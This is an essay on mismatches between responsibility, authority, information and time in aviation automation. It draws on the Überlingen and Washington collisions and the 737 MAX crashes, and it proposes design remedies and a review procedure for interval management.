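The Tupolev's pilot in command was responsible for the aircraft and had to choose between two opposite instructions, either of which he was free to follow. When the copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. He had time to act on the advisory, since pilots are expected to respond within five seconds and there were 36 seconds left before the collision. But he may not have known that TCAS coordinates its advice, so that when it tells one crew to climb, it normally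 tells the other to descend. The Tupolev's pilots had taken a TCAS course but had never practised responding to an advisory in a simulator.

The written rules did not settle the choice either. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warned pilots against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but also left them free to use their best judgement. The Tupolev's manual prohibited such manoeuvres, but described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and called the advice to climb a recommendation. BFU could not establish why the pilot in command made his choice, but found it understandable that he thought it was correct.

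The controller did not know about either advisory, because TCAS had no active data link to the ground. According to the BFU, his instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not acted. Under both ICAO and FAA procedures, his responsibility for separating the two aircraft ended when the Boeing's crew began to follow their advisory, about two seconds after it was issued. Five seconds later, the controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev, unaware that he was no longer responsible for separation.

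By the time the controller's radar screen could show the Boeing descending, he probably had too little time to work out a safe instruction. He would have had enough if the warnings meant for him had arrived. Technicians were changing the radar system that night, and their work had disabled the visual conflict alert without his knowledge. The alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, giving him some 47 seconds to order a normal descent and keep the aircraft properly separated.

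He was also working at two desks on two radio frequencies, because a delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen. The technicians had switched off the main telephone system and the backup did not work, so trying to call that airport took more of his attention. The second controller on the shift was resting in a lounge, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Two extra staff members in the control room might have helped, but nobody had explained their roles to him.

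The Karlsruhe controllers could see the danger two minutes ahead but had no authority over the aircraft, and they had to coordinate with Zurich before acting outside their own area. They tried to reach Zurich on the direct line eleven times. They could also have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the BFU considered this contrary to the rules and likely to cause confusion, and could not establish whether either crew was listening to that frequency.

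The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew descended against the TCAS advisory. The systemic causes it named were the incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS and the company's failure to keep every open workstation staffed at night.

In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilots' website Code7700, notes that American crews had already learned to put the advisory first.

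Engineers also changed TCAS. The version on both aircraft could reverse an advisory if the other aircraft manoeuvred the wrong way, but only once the two were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost level with each other, so they never met this condition. Version 7.1 can reverse an advisory in this situation, and European rules required it on existing airliners from December 2015.

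### Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet about to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on board the two aircraft died. The final report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), shows that clearly assigning responsibility can provide little protection.

The helicopter crew had accepted visual separation from the jet, so they were responsible for both staying clear and carrying out the manoeuvres. An analyst would have found no mismatch there. There was a mismatch for the jet, because its captain was responsible for its safety while the helicopter crew handled the separation. The tower controller still had to give traffic information and issue safety alerts.

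| Party | Main gap in its information | Time before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter crew | Which of several lights was the jet, and that it was circling to another runway | 1 min 57 s from the controller's first traffic call |
| Tower controller | That the helicopter crew had probably identified the wrong aircraft | 26 s from the conflict alert |
| Jet crew | Whether the helicopter was a serious threat | 19 s from the TCAS traffic advisory |

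The jet was approaching runway 1 from the south when the controller asked its crew to circle to runway 33 instead. The new path crossed the helicopter's route. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet and its circling approach, but because of interference they didn't hear the word "circling". The instructor pilot reported the traffic in sight almost immediately and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved.

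At that point, the jet was 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft approaching in the dark. From the helicopter, it looked like a point of light. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified it and had probably picked out the wrong aircraft. Only 5–7% of the airport's northbound arrivals in the previous year had used runway 33, so he had good reason to expect the traffic to be on his right, heading for runway 1.

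The jet became harder to see as the aircraft converged. In the last 30 seconds, it was to the instructor's left, outside the field of his night-vision goggles unless he turned his head. It hardly moved across the windscreen because it was on a collision course, and there were city lights behind it. Both pilots carried tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army crews seldom watched the tablets on these low routes, and the helmets could not receive the audio alerts.

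Earlier flight tests found that pilots who were looking in the right place but had no alert usually first saw a conflicting aircraft when it was within 1 or 2 nautical miles. The helicopter and jet were closing at about 200 knots, so that distance would have left 18 to 36 seconds before the collision.

When the conflict alert sounded in the tower, the controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. Twenty seconds before the collision, he asked the Black Hawk crew whether they had the jet in sight, and three seconds later he told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of that instruction. The instructor again reported an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation.

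The controller had the authority to separate the aircraft and still had time to act, though very little. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert, giving the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn, climb or descend, could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision. His question was a poor check because it was likely to get the same mistaken "yes" as before.

His workload helps explain why he chose the quicker question. He was handling helicopters and aeroplanes together, and he recalled feeling "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier, when he had about ten aircraft to manage. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12. He and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions in the last two minutes, or about one every four seconds. The supervisor, who had been supervising for more than two hours, had not divided the work between two controllers, although enough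 staff were present to do so.

The conflict alert also looked and sounded the same whether a conflict was minor or severe, and it could be heard behind 18 of the tower's transmissions in the preceding half hour. According to research cited by the NTSB, an estimated 81–87% of such alerts are nuisance alerts. It is unsurprising that a controller used to these alerts would take six seconds to respond to another.

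The jet's crew had the least power to intervene. TCAS announced "traffic" 19 seconds before the collision, but the jet was too low for it to issue a resolution advisory, which would have told the crew how to manoeuvre. Both pilots were busy with a demanding turn towards the runway. They could also hear the controller's side of the conversation, which would have suggested that the helicopter's crew had the jet in sight. They reacted about one second before impact.

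All three faults affected this crew. They had little information and very little time, and they had been trained not to manoeuvre unless they saw the traffic or received a stronger alert. The captain still had general legal authority over the aircraft, but could make little use of it without knowing which way to turn.

Visual separation had become the normal way to move helicopters past the airport. Without it, controllers would have had to keep helicopters and airliners 1.5 miles or 500 feet apart, often by holding helicopters or sending airliners around. Controllers therefore offered visual separation early, and crews routinely asked for it. One Army instructor admitted that he sometimes reported distant traffic in sight before he had found it. A controller who believed such a report would think the crew needed less help than they did.

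The NTSB put the FAA's decisions first in its statement of probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to the approach to runway 33, had not reviewed it as required, and had not acted on warnings about collisions. The NTSB listed the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation next, and also cited the helicopter crew's failure to apply visual separation effectively and the tower team's loss of awareness under a heavy workload.

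Another cause was the Army's failure to tell pilots how far their altimeters could be wrong. The helicopter was at about 278 feet on a route with a 200-foot ceiling, but its altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low while still within tolerance. The crew were responsible for staying below the ceiling and probably believed they were below it. In a sample of 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route, 49% exceeded the ceiling at some point.

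### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The crews in the two 737 MAX crashes had to work out what their own aircraft was doing, whereas the people in both collisions had to judge what other people were doing. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS used one sensor at a time. A pilot could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. To end the cycle, the crew had to cut off electrical power to the stabiliser's motor.

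Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise unwanted stabiliser movement and respond correctly within seconds. US investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser alone. On the accident flights, a faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with speed and altitude alerts. The pilots in the simulator therefore faced a much clearer problem than the accident crews did.

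The Lion Air crew had time to respond at first but lacked information, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, and the aircraft dived soon afterwards. On the aircraft's previous flight, a crew with a third pilot in the cockpit had met the same fault, cut off power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. They did not record the cut-off in the maintenance log.

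In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's transport safety committee listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, the missing guidance, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the incomplete log. The committee also criticised the crew's flying, use of checklists and communication.

Before the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and repeated the procedure for stopping it. The Ethiopian crew cut off power to the stabiliser motor, but they could not turn the manual wheel meant to replace it because the aircraft was flying fast with the stabiliser far out of position. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew knew about the system and had the authority to intervene, but they had little time and the manual control did not work under those loads. Whether a control works should therefore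 be checked separately from the three faults.

Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to MCAS and the faulty sensor data. US and French investigators agreed that MCAS was central but objected that the final report gave too little weight to the crew's handling of speed and trim. Reducing thrust earlier would have made the trim wheel easier to turn, so the crew's actions and the wheel's design both affected how much time the crew had.

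Of the three cases, the jet crew at Washington comes closest to a pure example of responsibility without authority, because their guidance discouraged them from manoeuvring on the only alert they received. The controllers in NASA's ground-based simulation are a clearer example, because they could not cancel the emergency program.

### Does the nearest human take the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame an accident in an automated system on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. Elish says the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's main examples are the Three Mile Island accident and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic.

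The claim is that the operator had limited control but was blamed anyway, and an analyst can check each part separately. The questions about authority, information and time address the first part. By that test, the jet crew at Washington and the Lion Air crew had much less control than their formal responsibility implied. The organisations were better placed to act, since the FAA had years of data on near misses and the power to move the helicopter route, and Zurich's managers knew that one controller worked alone at night.

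The official findings mostly contradict the second part. BFU listed the actions of the controller and the Tupolev crew as immediate causes, but it also examined the rules and management behind them. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the report criticised Skyguide, the controller's employer, most widely, and Skyguide accepted the criticism. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the press release on its final findings, likewise emphasises the FAA and the Army. In the Ethiopian case, the dispute was over whether the investigators had criticised the pilots too little.

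These findings do not exonerate the operators. The helicopter instructor reported traffic that he had probably not identified, and the Washington controller did not use a standard alert that was available. Elish's argument is about blame that exceeds a person's control, so it does not apply to every finding of human error.

German law excludes assigning blame or liability from the purpose of BFU's work, so its conclusions are weak evidence about how others assign blame. Outside the investigation, the consequences at Überlingen were most severe for the controller, the nearest human. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in 2004. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and gave three of them, all managers, suspended prison sentences. After the MAX crashes, Boeing's chief executive said that in some cases the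 pilots had not completely followed the company's procedures.

Elish's pattern may also be weakest in major accidents, because a long public investigation has the time and legal power to look beyond the operator. Minor incidents get much less attention. In May 2001, the same Zurich controller let two aircraft come too close while he was working a sector alone. Swiss investigators attributed this partly to his misjudgement and noted that no second controller was there to catch it. The company gave him a 30-minute debriefing and added a distance scale to the radar screens. Controllers were still working alone at night when the Tupolev and the Boeing collided 14 months later.

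## Deciding whether to remove a mismatch or support it

A designer who finds a mismatch can either remove it or help the responsible person manage it. Researchers disagree about which to try first, because some see mismatches as faults and others see some of them as safeguards.

### Fault or safeguard?

In *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2011) argue that nobody should have more responsibility than authority or ability, where ability includes time and tools as well as skill. They consider it unfair to give someone responsibility without enough authority and ability. The monitoring trials and Bainbridge's argument about fading skills add the practical objection that a mismatch can give people a job they do badly and leave them less able to take over when they have to.

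Flemisch and colleagues define authority as what an agent is allowed to do, including taking control back from another agent. By this definition, a captain who may disconnect the autopilot at any time has authority over the descent even while the computer is flying it. Their rule is a strong argument against double binds, but not against every mismatch.

Some mismatches may be worth keeping because a second party can catch the first one's errors. If the party doing the work makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 operations and the checker misses 10% of these errors, only one operation in 10,000 has an uncaught dangerous error.

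Amy Pritchett said in a 2026 talk that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights and that pilots usually deal with them quietly (Aerospace America, 2026). Accident statistics leave out these successes. However, these pilots run the flight as well as monitor it, so the figure is stronger evidence for keeping a capable person involved than for having someone only monitor.

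Adding a second person can also make the first less careful. In the two experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants cross-checked an automated system, either alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Psychologists call this reduced effort social loafing. Even the pair's combined results were no better than one person's.

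The loss can cancel most of the benefit of a second person. If someone working alone finds 80% of failures, two people who work just as hard and miss failures independently would find 96% between them. If each person finds 25% fewer, or 60% of all failures, the pair would find only 84%.

When participants working in pairs expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. This suggests that two people who share responsibility for a check should each know which part is theirs and that someone will review how well they did it.

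People may also put in less effort when their partner is a machine. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* describes an experiment in which people inspecting products for about 90 minutes found fewer defects when they believed they were on a team with a robot. They saw the robot's work but did not work directly with it, and they knew researchers were watching them.

### What a useful check requires

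A check can prevent harm only if the checker has a separate way of detecting the error, enough information to recognise it, time to respond and the power to intervene. The Washington controller's last question to the helicopter crew was not an independent check, and the Karlsruhe controllers lacked the power to intervene.

Giving a checker the information it needs can make it less independent. Bhattacharyya points out that a monitor needs the same information as the agent doing the work, or something equivalent. But if both use the same source, an error in it can mislead them both. In the earlier example, if a fifth of the dangerous errors come from data that both parties use, the checker misses all of these and 10% of the rest, or 28% of the total. The rate of uncaught errors then rises from 1 to 2.8 in 10,000. Where possible, the checker should have equally good information from a different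 source.

### Giving the work back

The most direct remedy is for the responsible person to do the work. This removes the need for a check and keeps the person in practice. Bhattacharyya reviews a simulator study of ways to divide responsibility for separation between pilots and controllers. The study suggested that keeping pilots engaged in the task may be better than having them rely on automation alone.

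Returning a function to the person responsible for it adds work and loses any precision that the automation provided. Bone (2019), in *Air Traffic Controller use of Interval Management during Terminal Area Metering*, tested interval management with nine controllers in simulated arrivals at Phoenix. The spacing of aircraft using it had a standard deviation of 4.1 seconds, half that of other aircraft. A designer who returned speed control to the controllers would lose much of this consistency.

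Giving work back to a person may not fix a mismatch, because the person may get it back in name only. A controller who reads out whatever speed a computer proposes has authority for issuing the speed, so the allocation table shows no mismatch for that task. But the controller still depends on the computer's calculation and may be unable to judge it.

Designers can make room for the returned work by automating other tasks. According to Brinkmann, who also reported on the 2026 talk, Pritchett would like automation to tune the radios and run routine system checks while pilots keep flying.

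### Moving the responsibility

In her talk, Pritchett also objected to assigning responsibility to automation. She argued that a person can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but "the human cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome". She said current designs let automation act freely while a person has to spot subtle problems and take over at once, often in situations they rarely practise.

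Pilots cannot transfer their legal responsibility, but regulators can reassign it. The FAA's Part 108 proposal, for example, would make drone companies responsible.

There is a good case for holding operators and manufacturers answerable, because they make decisions that a crew cannot change in flight. An airline chooses its equipment and training, and a manufacturer decides how its software responds to a faulty sensor. Being answerable gives them a reason to correct a bad design before someone has to compensate for it.

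Flemisch and colleagues compare a human working with automation to a rider on a horse. The rider keeps most of the responsibility, even on a loose rein, and the breeder or owner is responsible only if the horse behaves outside the accepted range. In aircraft, crews would be responsible for using automation as intended, and manufacturers would be responsible when it behaves in ways they had ruled out. Crews and manufacturers would have to agree in advance on what counts as normal behaviour, which is difficult for software that meets unforeseen conditions.

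If a crew is not going to monitor a system continuously, the manufacturer has to provide one that can work independently, as engine control computers do. Pilots cannot take over these computers' functions in flight, so certification puts particular emphasis on this ability. The pilot in command is still legally responsible for the flight, but the design does not depend on the pilot correcting the computer.

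Moving responsibility to an organisation fails when nobody in it can act during the flight. A manufacturer, for example, can pay compensation after a crash but cannot take over the controls to prevent one. If the same pilot still has to notice the fault and respond, the new rule changes who pays but does not reduce the monitoring, so Pritchett's criticism of the pilot's role would still apply.

A designer could also move responsibility to another person who is already doing the work. In interval management, this would make the crew responsible for separation from the aircraft ahead. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, opposes this in *Interval Management* because crews lack a complete picture of the surrounding traffic. Under the European ATM Master Plan, the crew instead takes temporary responsibility for the spacing task, while the controller remains responsible for separation.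 This makes clear who is responsible for the chosen spacing, which the general US rules leave open, but the controller still has to monitor the minimum distance.

### Adding a usable way to intervene

A person who can see a problem but cannot correct it needs a control, a communication channel or permission to act. The method can be simple. *A Study into Interval Management* (2025), by the international controllers' federation IFATCA, explains that controllers in US airline trials could end the spacing by cancelling it formally or by giving the crew a new speed. Controllers assign speeds every day, so they are unlikely to forget how to use the second option.

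An override that people seldom use can still be essential, so low use alone doesn't justify removing it. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which is unrelated to Johnson's flight-deck study, describes a competition in which operators remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot. In one task, one team's operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1% moved the joints individually, and without this option the team would have failed three of its five runs.

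Adding an override requires training and makes unnecessary interventions possible. The override may also fail in the conditions where people need it, as the manual trim wheel did on the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. Testing an override only in normal operation would not reveal this.

### Supplying the missing information

About 78% of the controllers in Bone's trial were concerned about not knowing which speeds an aircraft would fly or when it would change speed. They trusted the crews but felt "out-of-the-loop", especially when two aircraft were close to the minimum distance. Working controllers had a similar complaint. The FAA's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance* (2025) covers two years in which controllers at the Albuquerque centre issued more than 1,475 interval management clearances to American Airlines flights. They said they would be more inclined to use the procedure if their displays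 showed the information they needed.

Bone tried three sets of display features. The basic set showed which aircraft were using interval management and the status of each operation. The second added a colour cue, and the third also predicted the spacing. Most controllers found the prediction helpful, but they rated their ability to detect spacing problems about the same with all three sets.

The controllers also detected every overtake that the researchers staged, but each controller faced one every day and so had reason to expect it. The trial shows that controllers can recognise an overtake, but not how well they would notice one after months without any.

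New displays cost money and take up attention. The typical mistake is adding too much information, particularly with alarms that people learn to ignore. Information also cannot help someone who would have too little time to act even if warned immediately.

### Automation that asks for help

Pritchett compares good automation to a subordinate who can work without constant supervision and knows when to call the boss. She wants automation that can do four things:

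- announce what it is doing and why;
- recognise when it is reaching its limits and ask for help;
- adapt to changing goals and conditions;
- explain its strategy in terms that a busy pilot or controller can quickly grasp.

The explanation should resemble what one pilot might tell another, such as a plan to slow down if the aircraft meets turbulence. In an earlier talk, covered in Volpe Center's *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017), Pritchett said that researchers do not yet understand what makes two pilots coordinate so well. Her demands are therefore more a goal than a finished specification.

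Bone's trial included a simple version of a request for help. The controller's display showed an alert when interval management could not find a speed that would achieve the spacing, and 89% of controllers found the alert helpful.

Automation may not detect its own failure. MCAS kept pushing the nose down because its sensor data appeared to require it. In Bone's staged overtakes, the pilot acknowledged the clearance but held a constant speed instead of starting interval management, so the onboard equipment would have had no failed calculation to report.

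People may also stop watching because they expect the automation to alert them. As an invented example, suppose an attentive person finds 80% of failures, while someone who waits for alerts catches every failure the automation flags but only 20% of the rest. If the automation flags a share *a* of its failures, the person waiting for alerts catches *a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) of them, which is more than 80% only if *a* is above 75%. If *a* is 60%, that person catches 68%, fewer than the attentive person. A reviewer should ask for the real figures and how much warning each alert gives.

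### Interdependence analysis

Johnson and colleagues developed a method for working out what people and machines need from each other. Interdependence analysis looks for three properties:

- **Observability:** each party can see what it needs to know about the other's condition and the shared task.
- **Predictability:** each party can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan its own.
- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does, whether through a command, a suggestion or a warning.

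The analyst lists the tasks and the skills, knowledge and resources each one requires. For each possible division of the work, the analyst then colours one column for the agent doing the task and another for each agent that might help:

| Colour | Agent doing the task | Agent that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
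| Orange | Can do part of it but needs help | Must help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The colours show where help is necessary or useful, and the analyst turns each form of help into a design requirement. In an example based on work by Terrence Fong, a robot can avoid obstacles but cannot always tell whether one is passable, which a person could judge more reliably. The person has to see the obstacle (observability), the robot has to ask before going ahead (predictability), and the answer has to change what the robot does (directability). Fong's solution sent an image of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question to a handheld computer. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

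The analysis can also show when automation removes a useful check. In the robot competition, the team tried to automate grasping and lifting a hose by replaying a recorded sequence of movements. The robot could not verify its own grip, and the operator could not check it during the continuous replay. After repeated failures, the team let the operator preview, pause, change, repeat or skip each step. In the five competition runs of this task, 8 of 50 sequences failed, and the operator recovered from all 8.

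The team finished first among 26, completing 52 tasks to the runner-up's 39. This is good evidence that the design worked, but it does not show how much interdependence analysis contributed, because the teams also differed in software, experience and operators.

### Applying it to interval management

Interdependence analysis covers what agents can do but has no column for responsibility, so the analyst must add one. Suppose the onboard equipment calculates a spacing speed, the crew flies it, and the controller remains responsible for minimum separation. The analyst rates the crew and equipment yellow because they may follow the wrong aircraft or miss a speed change, and also rates the controller yellow, as a helper who could catch those errors.

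Each property then leads to a requirement for the controller's workstation:

| The controller must be able to | Without new equipment | Proposed design |
|---|---|---|
| Observe which aircraft the equipment is following and whether spacing is active | Rely on the crew's reply and the radar picture | Show the followed aircraft and the spacing status reported by the equipment |
| Predict the next speed change and the resulting distance | Infer them from changes on radar | Show each new speed when the crew receives it, with a predicted distance |
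| Direct the aircraft if the distance becomes too small | Radio a new speed or cancel the spacing | Keep the radio instruction and show that the crew has ended the spacing |

The main design change is to send the equipment's target aircraft, status and commanded speed to the controller's display. The ground computer should calculate the predicted distance from radar data instead of copying the aircraft's prediction, so an onboard error does not also corrupt the check.

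The display should alert the controller only if a missed speed change is likely to cause a loss of separation, because an alarm for every deviation from the commanded speed would soon become a nuisance. The FAA found that crews sometimes deviated from commanded speeds, and they may have good reasons, such as the aircraft's configuration.

To see how much time this could save, suppose two aircraft are 4.5 miles apart and the minimum separation is 3 miles. The aircraft behind misses a speed reduction and flies 20 knots faster than the one ahead. It closes one mile every 180 seconds and reaches the minimum after 270 seconds. With the response times from the earlier test example, correcting the problem takes 120 seconds.

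A controller who notices only after the gap has closed by a mile has 90 seconds left, which is too late to keep the minimum separation. An alert 20 seconds after the missed change would leave 250 seconds, so the controller could take up to 130 seconds to notice it and still intervene in time. A simulator trial with rare, unexpected failures would show whether controllers do so.

This design leaves the mismatch in place, which is reasonable because having the controller set the speeds again would reduce precision, and making the crew responsible for separation would assign it to people who see less of the traffic. If the trial showed that controllers still intervened too late, the designer would have to reconsider both options.

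### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can apply the following steps to each important mismatch in a proposed operation:

1. Choose a failure that could cause harm. Record who performs the action, who is responsible for the outcome, and which rule assigns that responsibility.
2. Calculate how long the responsible person has to notice the failure, after allowing time to decide, communicate and correct it. If no time remains even with an immediate warning, remove the mismatch or change the operation to provide more time.
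3. Check that the person has the necessary information, a source of evidence independent of the party being checked, and a control that works during the failure. Add whatever is missing.
4. If the person still cannot make a useful check, give them the work itself, provided they can do it alongside their other duties. Otherwise, move responsibility to a party that can control the outcome, and name the person who will act during the flight.
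5. Repeat the analysis for the whole operation, including everyone whose work the remedy changes.
6. Test the remedy with the chosen failure, at a time participants do not expect.
7. If no remedy works, reject the operation or limit it to conditions in which the responsible person can cope, such as lighter traffic.

The fifth step matters because a remedy can create new needs. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a guide dog helps a blind person navigate, but the person now needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

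Several signs suggest that a remedy has only moved the problem:

- The rules name a company as responsible, but the same pilot still has to detect and correct every fault.
- The responsible person makes fewer checks because they can no longer see what they are supposed to check.
- Total workload is equal, but only because one side does everything and the other checks it, as in one of the balanced allocations for Schiphol.
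- A new alarm replaces continuous monitoring, but nobody is responsible for noticing when the alarm fails.
- The average warning comes earlier, but the most urgent failures still leave too little time.
- One person's workload falls while another's rises at the moment when both may need to respond.
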